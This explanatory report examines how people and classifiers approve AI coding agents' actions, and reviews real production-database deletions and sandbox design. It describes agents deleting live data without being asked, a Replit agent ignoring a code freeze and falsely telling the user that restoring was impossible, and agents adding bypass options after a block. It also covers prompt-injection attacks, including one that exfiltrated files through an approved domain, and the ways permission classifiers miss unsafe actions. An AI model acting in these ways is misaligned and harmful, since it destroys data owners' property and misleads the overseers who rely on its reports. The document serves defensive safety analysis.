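*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better prompt helps. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that describes only this step gives the user no reason to refuse. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

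| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

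Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from a log to a single statement of the consequence, may have made no difference, since the 95% interval for the change runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The better prompts also took longer to judge. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short description. Few developers are likely to spend nearly an hour a day reviewing requests.

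In both independent experiments, people made fewer than 20 decisions, and between 39% and 50% of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. Real work is closer to Anthropic's test, and people find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. The independent experiments also used everyday actions described in plain language, whereas judging a shell command takes technical knowledge. The true rate for developers on their own projects could be well above 13.6%, but nobody has measured it.

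### What users do in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. Like a high override rate for drug alerts, this rate does not prove that users are inattentive, because most commands are safe.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can run other commands. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Factory workers and car owners had also bypassed safety devices they found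 inconvenient.

Yan's participants had the opposite habit, with a similar result. One group could set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. This group blocked about 40% of such actions, a smaller share than people who had no rules and answered a prompt every time.

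Developers describe the fatigue themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 107 about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people may be saving their attention for the requests that seem to need it. These are self-reports, however, and few people in Anthropic's test noticed the swapped command, even though it was clearly dangerous.

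### Why people read a plan and not a prompt

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before it starts editing. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Differences in attention don't explain all of this gap, because rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to improve it, while refusing a command usually means something is wrong. According to the documentation, a user who wants to change a plan picks "No, keep planning" and explains what should be different.

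The rest of the gap probably exists because plans are easier to judge than permission prompts, and users have more reason to correct them. A plan arrives at the beginning, before the user has turned to something else, and describes the work in terms of the user's goal. Anyone who knows what they want can see whether the plan would achieve it, and correcting it then saves time later. A permission prompt arrives in the middle of the task and shows a single technical step. To judge it, the user must work out what the command does, what it would affect on their computer, and how it fits with everything the agent has done so far, and refusing it delays the result.

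A survey of 203 developers supports this explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common reason for stepping in, mentioned by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful with its actions. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

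Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This is a poor result for training, which tries to change behaviour by making people aware of a risk. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code reviewed four types of action more closely, including destructive commands, but the survey can't show whether this habit made them more careful or whether careful people adopt it.

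Even a carefully read plan can lead to unsafe commands. A plan to tidy up old files can be sensible, but one of the commands that carry it out may delete the wrong folder. The first option for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so one considered decision may cover many commands that the user never sees.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, explains which actions the automated check reviews. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because developers can normally reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

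The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it that a dangerous action is harmless. It also does not see the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. The review has two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass here and run at once.
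2. If the filter objects, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or lets the action go ahead.

At Anthropic, a user once asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier flagged this as far more access than the user had requested. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. It hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

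The March article gives these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongful blocks among the 10,000 real actions from about 850 to about 40, but it lets through more of the dangerous actions. A wrongful block also does little harm, since the agent usually tries another route without interrupting anyone. Unlike people, the classifier doesn't become habituated to false alarms.

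The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from real mistakes by an agent that was trying to help. It represents about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

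### When the request is ambiguous

Independent tests have concentrated on this weakness and found much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, such as cancelling old computing jobs when some of them belonged to coworkers. Of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted, 115 (81%) went ahead. Some of these were file edits, which the classifier never reviews. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with the classifier and 29.7% with no checks.

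Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their test measures how the classifier performs on hard cases, not how often such cases arise.

In November 2026, a second group ran the same tasks on newer versions of three agents. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93%). Claude Code's checker blocked the other 46% of forbidden actions, but it also blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), and the difference between those rates could be due to chance. Using a stronger model from the same company did not reduce the share of forbidden actions that the Codex and Qwen Code checkers approved.

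The main problem was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule to delete only one's own files. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions to the same checkers:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
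|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the three agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The improvement would be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, and a busy user may not think of every limit in advance. Some errors also remained. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked limited or reversible.

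The six commands that only people caught came from Anthropic's experiment, which used clearly dangerous commands that a reviewer can recognise without knowing anything about the project. When the danger depends on what the user meant, the user has information that the classifier lacks, so a human check could add more than 0.6 points. These tests do not show how much more, because neither Ji's group nor Yang's asked people to review the same actions.

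### Which level automated approval belongs to

The classifier counts as an engineering control because it works without the user's attention, and it checks the two-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first.

Yet the classifier is less predictable than the engineering controls on a railway or a radiotherapy machine. TPWS, the railway's automatic brake, responds to the same speed in the same way every time. The classifier doesn't tire as a human supervisor would, but it has to infer from a few lines of text what a person would have wanted, so it sometimes misinterprets instructions and its answers vary. Yang's group submitted the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's checker three times without changing the request, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

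The classifier's place in the ranking therefore depends on the hazard. It did far better than a prompt, and nearly as well as a good guard, against commands that are dangerous in themselves, but it was unreliable against actions that are dangerous only because of an unstated limit. It is also less independent than a separate hardware interlock, since the agent and the classifier are both language models from the same company and may miss the same hazards.

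Claude Code also has stricter controls. A user or an employer can write a "deny" rule, which blocks a listed kind of action in every mode. Anthropic also instructs the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site. To do one of these, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally, as with the deliberately inconvenient override at Penn Medicine. This prevents the classifier from approving such an action by wrongly inferring consent, but it must still identify the action correctly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in how much users could see and control.

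### How far to trust the company's figures

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. Auto mode lets its agent work longer without supervision, and the company says teams and businesses using it produce about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also designed the comparison between its classifier and the testers, and its other evidence has weaknesses too.

A model graded real sessions that the company's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not the rate of harm in ordinary use.

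Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, also tested auto mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent in material it reads. The firm made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models, and none succeeded. But even with the permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models, which is less than one in 720. The test shows that the models resisted these attacks, but it provides almost no evidence of how much protection the classifier added.

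Another firm, Apollo Research, tested the classifier more directly with artificial attacks, including some that Anthropic had not seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not predict the miss rate in normal use.

Independent developer Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people cannot stay careful when they have to approve actions every few steps. He points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

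### Human review of production systems

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". This advice seems to give the most dangerous commands to the reviewers who caught only 13.6% of them. It makes more sense if the prompts are rare. Auto mode still asks about any action covered by a user's "ask" rule, so a developer could reserve prompts for production and let the classifier handle the rest.

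Showing fewer prompts may not be enough to stop people from approving dangerous actions. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model handled the routine actions and passed only 10 of the 18 actions to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who had to answer all 18 prompts.

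The results of Hossain and colleagues suggest that prompts should show the user's original restriction and the full consequence alongside the command, which would make a production prompt more like a plan. Half a minute of reading is reasonable for a request that comes once a week. Even with the best of their prompts, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Willison responded to the announcement by looking for a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

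## A production database deleted by an AI agent, examined at each level of control

Keeping an agent away from harmful tools, as Willison wanted, requires knowing which tools it can reach. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, did not know this about the AI coding agent it was using. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent took about nine seconds to delete the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

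The company's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts of the incident. They agree on what the agent did but disagree about the credential it used and how much Railway's design was to blame.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database.

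To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password to send commands to an online service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request with the token, the delete command and the volume's ID. Railway's system accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held the production data.

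The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model generates such an explanation afterward, and the explanation may not describe what produced the command.

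### What Railway recovered

PocketOS got its data back. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The agent's request had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems.

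For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes once Crane was in touch with its chief executive, Jake Cooper. The recovery from backup, which Crane announced on the Sunday, came too late for the rental firms' Saturday customers.

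### The five levels for an agent's actions

The hazard here is an irreversible action, because deleting a database does little lasting harm if somebody can restore it a minute later. The people who need protection are the data's owners, which at PocketOS included the company, the rental firms and their customers. A factory worker who ignores a rule may get hurt, and so has a reason to follow it, but an agent loses nothing by deleting a database.

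With an AI agent, administrative controls depend on both people and the agent. People write the agent's instructions and decide what it can access, and the agent has to follow those instructions. NIOSH's distinction between the top three levels and the bottom two therefore becomes whether a control still works when the agent does the wrong thing.

| Level | Control | Would it have protected PocketOS's data? |
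|---|---|---|
| Elimination | No production credential within the agent's reach | Yes |
| Substitution | A test copy to work on | No, the agent was already working on one |
| Substitution | Deletion that people can undo for 48 hours | Yes, after an interruption |
| Engineering | A token that can only manage domains | Yes |
| Engineering | Deletion protection on the database | Only if the token could not switch it off |
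| Engineering | Backups that the token cannot delete | Yes, after an interruption |
| Administrative | Written instructions to the agent | No, the agent had them |
| Warning | A prompt that the agent can answer | Probably not |
| Warning | A prompt that only a person can answer | Possibly |

### Keeping the credential out of reach

If the token had not been on the computer, the agent could not have deleted the volume, whatever it tried. Keeping it off is the most reliable control on the list and costs little. It is less convenient, because somebody must either change domains by hand or keep the token in a separate system that makes the changes on request.

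People have to find a hazard before they can eliminate it, and PocketOS did not see the token as a danger. Crane writes that the company would never have stored it if anyone had known what it could do. Developers' computers tend to accumulate old credentials in configuration files and scripts, and an agent can search all of those files in seconds. Looking for forgotten credentials is an administrative task that someone must repeat, although limits on the environment where the agent runs can reduce how much depends on it.

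Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, took a stricter approach after an agent deleted his production systems in February 2026. His agents can propose changes to his infrastructure, but he now reviews each change and runs all commands himself. This removes the agents' access, but he loses much of the time they were saving him, and he could still delete the database by mistake.

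### Test copies and deletions that can be undone

A test copy is a substitute for the real database, since the agent can do the same work on it and a mistake does much less harm. PocketOS had a staging copy, but the token worked on both staging and production. A test copy protects the original only if the agent's credentials for the copy don't work on the original.

The other substitution is to replace immediate deletion with a "soft delete", which hides the data and marks it as deleted but erases it only after a delay. Railway's dashboard already worked this way, giving customers 48 hours to change their minds. Abdelwahab explains that a deletion there starts a process that calculates a later time for erasing the volume. But a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once.

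Railway's staff knew about this difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume that was deleted through the API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, an employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Dashboard users, who are mostly people and can pause to read a message, therefore had more protection than programs using the API, which can't.

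After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. With that delay, PocketOS would still have gone offline that Friday, but Crane could have undone the deletion himself as soon as he noticed. However, Railway now has to store deleted data for two more days, and a customer who wants data erased immediately, perhaps for legal reasons, has to wait.

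A soft delete protects only against the kind of deletion it was designed for. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after a command erased the tables inside a database. The volume still existed, so there was no volume deletion to undo. Someone replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. docrocket-mad objected that Railway had used its own disaster backups to recover PocketOS's data.

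### Narrower tokens

Crane and Railway disagree most about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. But he concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear, and that the easiest route gave the token more access than it needed.

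A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, but he does not mention any limit on what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token to manage the live site's domains, it had to work in production, where it might also have allowed the agent to delete the volume. A token for staging alone would have blocked this deletion, but it could not have changed the live site's domains. Crane wants tokens limited by operation as well, so that one made for domains can change only domains. That limit would have prevented the deletion even though the agent had the token.

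Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The provider has to build and explain the options, and the customer has to find out what each task requires and create a separate token for it. If a token is too narrow, the task fails, and the quickest fix is to create a broader one. Railway has said it will reconsider how it presents the options. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which keeps no tokens on the disk, uses short-lived ones and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. His claim that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool.

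### Deletion protection and separate backups

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) describes an incident in which the same command could delete both a database and its backup. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had moved to a new laptop without this file, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates.

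Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive with the old state file, which listed the real course platform. The agent unpacked the archive, replaced the current state file with the old one, and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which removes everything listed in the state file. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with its snapshots, the automatic backups he had been relying on.

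Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded his support contract that night to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his bill. PocketOS was rescued in much the same way. In both cases, the customer had not planned on the surviving copy and did not control it, and the agent's credentials could not delete it.

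Crane criticises Railway for storing customers' ordinary backups on the same volume as the data. Railway's documentation mentioned that wiping the volume deletes them, but he considers it misleading to call them backups. According to PC Gamer, when critics said he was blaming everyone except PocketOS, he compared the missing safeguards to air bags that a customer has paid for but the car doesn't have. The comparison suits backups well because they, like air bags, have to work after someone has made a mistake. Grigorev, by contrast, blamed himself for his incident, writing that he had relied too much on the agent and on backups he had not fully tested.

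The value of separation is easy to calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 2% chance each year of deleting its database by mistake, and that one restore in ten fails. With a separate backup, the chance of losing the data for good is

0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002,

or once in 500 years. If the same command deletes the backup, it is 0.02, or once in 50 years, however reliable the backup system is otherwise.

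Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and tests them every night. An automated process creates a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query to check that it works, and then stops it, so he pays only for storage. The failed interlock on the Polish radiotherapy machine needed a daily test like this. The process also leaves him with a recent copy he can switch to if production goes down.

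He has also turned on deletion protection, a setting that blocks delete commands until someone switches it off. It works like an interlock against an accidental command, but he acknowledges that a separate command can disable it. An agent trying to get around the block could send that command too, if its credentials allow it. Deletion protection is therefore an engineering control only when the agent lacks permission to remove it, and is otherwise closer to a hospital's soft stop.

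The best protection for data erased inside a database is a continuous record of changes. Railway's backup guide describes an optional feature that copies this record to separate storage, so a customer can return the database to any moment it covers, such as just before a bad command. Restoring an ordinary backup, according to the guide, removes any newer ones, so an agent that picks the wrong date could delete the better backups, although Railway keeps the previous volume.

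### Written rules and the Replit code freeze

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules. In its explanation, the agent quoted one that prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, although its purpose clearly did. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the restrictions belong in the tokens and the provider's API.

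In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the production database anyway, then generated a message stating that it had broken explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

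By SaaStr's own account, there were eleven warnings in capital letters. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version, but he recovered the data himself. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the app was a demo, though the deleted data was real.

The freeze failed because it existed only as text in the conversation. Replit had no setting that could enforce it, and the agent could still send commands to the database. Replit also used one database for previews, testing and production, while SaaStr had assumed that each had its own. A twelfth warning would not have changed any of this. The freeze was like a factory sign telling workers not to start a machine that still has power, when a lock on the switch would prevent anyone from starting it.

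Instructions still help. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the agents attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs once a sentence in the request stated what they could touch. But when an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval), which here is

3 ÷ 384 ≈ 0.8%.

An agent that failed at that rate would break a rule about once in 128 comparable tasks. That is an upper limit, and the real rate may be far lower, but a company whose agents run thousands of tasks cannot rely on an instruction alone to protect its only copy of something. Writing a rule takes almost no effort, so it is a good addition to a stronger control.

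Within days, Replit changed its design and began giving each app separate development and production databases, which SaaStr believes would have prevented the deletion. Replit also made it easier to restore earlier versions and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts that this mode is a true code freeze, because the user has to choose to stay in it.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data from a separate, read-only copy. When Replit first separated the development and production databases, developers had to move changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit now applies changes to the production database's structure when the user publishes a new version of the app. If the agent removes a column from the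 development database, publishing can therefore remove that column and its data from production.

Replit controls this remaining route with a combination of levels. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of production, and waits for the user's approval, which the agent cannot give. One of its prompts has an unsafe default, because Replit drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms the rename. If someone removes the whole production database, Replit can recover it within seven days of its removal.

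### Asking before deleting

Crane complains that Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. But a confirmation prompt sent through the API would have gone to the agent, which could have answered it and continued.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that when a database tool blocks a dangerous command from an automated program, the error message often names the option that bypasses the block. An agent trying to finish its task may then add that option. In one case Madden cites, a request to add a single field ended with 87 deleted tables. Madden works for Prisma, which makes one of these tools and has since changed it to block the most destructive commands from an agent until a person consents. This safeguard works only if the tool detects that an agent is running it.

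Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message or an email to a person. He had not asked for any deletion, so a message that Friday about deleting a production volume might well have alarmed him. An ordinary permission prompt in the editor would have been less helpful, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. Most of Anthropic's testers had approved commands that were much more obviously dangerous.

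Grigorev's agent told him beforehand that it would use Terraform's destroy command because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. That sounded logical to him, so he let it continue. The agent did not mention which state file Terraform was using, which was the source of the danger. Earlier, it had advised him to keep the new website's systems separate from the course platform's, but he ignored this advice because sharing them would save $5 to $10 a month.

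Requiring a person's approval for every deletion would also disrupt legitimate automation. Abdelwahab points out that deployment scripts depend on the API carrying out commands immediately, and developers may create and delete temporary databases many times a day. Requiring approval only in production would reduce the disruption. A 48-hour delay avoids it altogether, since scripts do not have to wait for approval.

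### Two later deletions

In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied a website's production database with a command that did not look like a deletion. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the developer had connected the agent directly to the database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands on its own. The agent ran Prisma's "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma can make this comparison using a "shadow database", a temporary database that it erases and rebuilds each time. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma erased the production data.

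Prisma erased all 22 tables and rebuilt most of them from an outdated description. Two tables were missing from the description and were not rebuilt. The site was a personal project. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of it.

A person reading "diff" in a permission prompt would have had little reason to expect data loss. An instruction against deleting data would have helped only if the agent had recognised that the command would delete data. Railway's type of soft delete would not have helped either, because the database itself remained. A read-only credential or a separate test database with its own credentials would have prevented the accident.

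Prisma's documentation already warned users not to enter the same address for both databases. Prisma 8, the new version, has no shadow database, because it compares two written descriptions of the database structure without connecting to any database. It also has no command to reset a database. These changes eliminate two hazards from the tool, though people moving from the previous version lose some features for now. Madden admits that the changes cannot stop an agent that has the production password from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans a service that takes a backup and then makes database changes on the agent's behalf, so that the agent never needs the password.

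The second incident is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an October 2026 report that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of the Swedish version of the competition show *The Challenge*. The backup system failed, so the editors had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. The report relies on unnamed sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

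Both explanations could be true, since a person may have given the agent more access than it needed. Either way, the editors needed a working backup, and a nightly restore test like Grigorev's would probably have revealed the fault before the editors found it.

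## Sandboxes, narrow permissions and fixed plans for AI agents

Besides keeping backups, which help only after an agent has destroyed something, developers can restrict what the agent is able to do. These restrictions still work when the agent's language model chooses a dangerous action. A sandbox limits the files and networks that the agent's commands can reach. Permission rules limit which actions the agent can take and what it can act on. A fixed plan sets the agent's list of actions before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written.

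Sandboxes, narrow permissions and fixed plans all work outside the model, because the model cannot be relied on to enforce a firm limit. An operating system can mark part of a computer's memory as data, and the processor will then not run anything stored there as instructions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that language models have no such division. The user's request and the text of a web page reach the model as one stream of words, and it cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from any in the page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and does not assume that it can be solved.

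Training makes prompt injection less likely to work but does not rule it out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times.

### The operating-system sandbox

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox built into Claude Code. The user supplies a list of folders and internet domains, and the operating system enforces it on the agent's shell commands. By default, a command can write only inside the project folder, but it can read nearly everything on the computer. Network traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved domains. Any program a command starts inherits the same limits, so the agent can't get around them by writing a script.

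The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send the user's passwords to an attacker. Without the file limit, it could alter system files to give itself network access.

Commands that stay inside the sandbox can run without a permission prompt. Anthropic first reported in 2025 that this reduced the number of prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many accidents were prevented, and the participants in Yan's experiment were no more careful when they had fewer requests to judge. The safety benefit comes mainly from the sandbox's limits on the commands that now run without a prompt.

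Such limits can stop attacks that a well-trained model cannot. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like ordinary setup instructions, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model and its classifiers had nothing suspicious to detect. A network limit blocks the transfer no matter who asked for it, and a file limit can keep the agent from reading the credentials.

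The default settings would have helped PocketOS less. They let commands read nearly the whole computer, so the agent could still have found the stray token. The network limit would have stopped the deletion only if nobody had approved Railway's domain, and a developer whose company runs on Railway has good reason to approve it.

### What a sandbox lets through

Attackers can steal data through an approved domain. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system. Its network filter must allow traffic to Anthropic's own service for the product to work. Outside researchers placed a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload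 because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

Anthropic concluded that approving a domain allows access to every function available there, including uploads. The filter now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Claude Code's sandbox has a similar weakness if the user approves a broad domain such as github.com, where anyone can open an account and receive files.

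Anthropic notes that the sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in file tools or its connections to other services. A user can enclose those too by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Even then, the agent can damage anything the user has let it change, such as the project's files.

Another gap was that Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings can start a program automatically, so if someone downloaded an attacker's project, the attacker's program could run before they answered the question. Anthropic fixed this by reading the settings only after the user agrees, which added what Norman calls an interlock.

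If the sandbox cannot start because a required component is missing, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs the commands without a sandbox. A safe interlock would stop the work instead. An organisation can change a setting to make Claude Code stop, but somebody has to know that the setting exists.

### The upkeep of a sandbox

Some common tools do not work inside the sandbox. One is Docker, which developers use to package and run software, and the documentation suggests letting it run outside. Other tools need access to additional folders or domains. Anthropic's March article called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users must configure each new capability. It contrasted sandboxing with a setting that skips all permission checks, which needs no maintenance and gives no protection.

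Maintaining the limits gives users a reason to widen them until they restrict little, or to switch the sandbox off. In Claude Code, when the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can ask to run it outside the sandbox, and the user sees an ordinary permission prompt. This keeps the work moving, but the limit then depends on the person who was already approving nearly everything. An organisation can turn the option off, though more tasks will fail.

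Stronger isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. The first version of Cowork ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the virtual machine, leaving inside only the code that the agent runs, so Claude could help with such failures. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve records of the agent's activity afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

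### Permission rules in ordinary code

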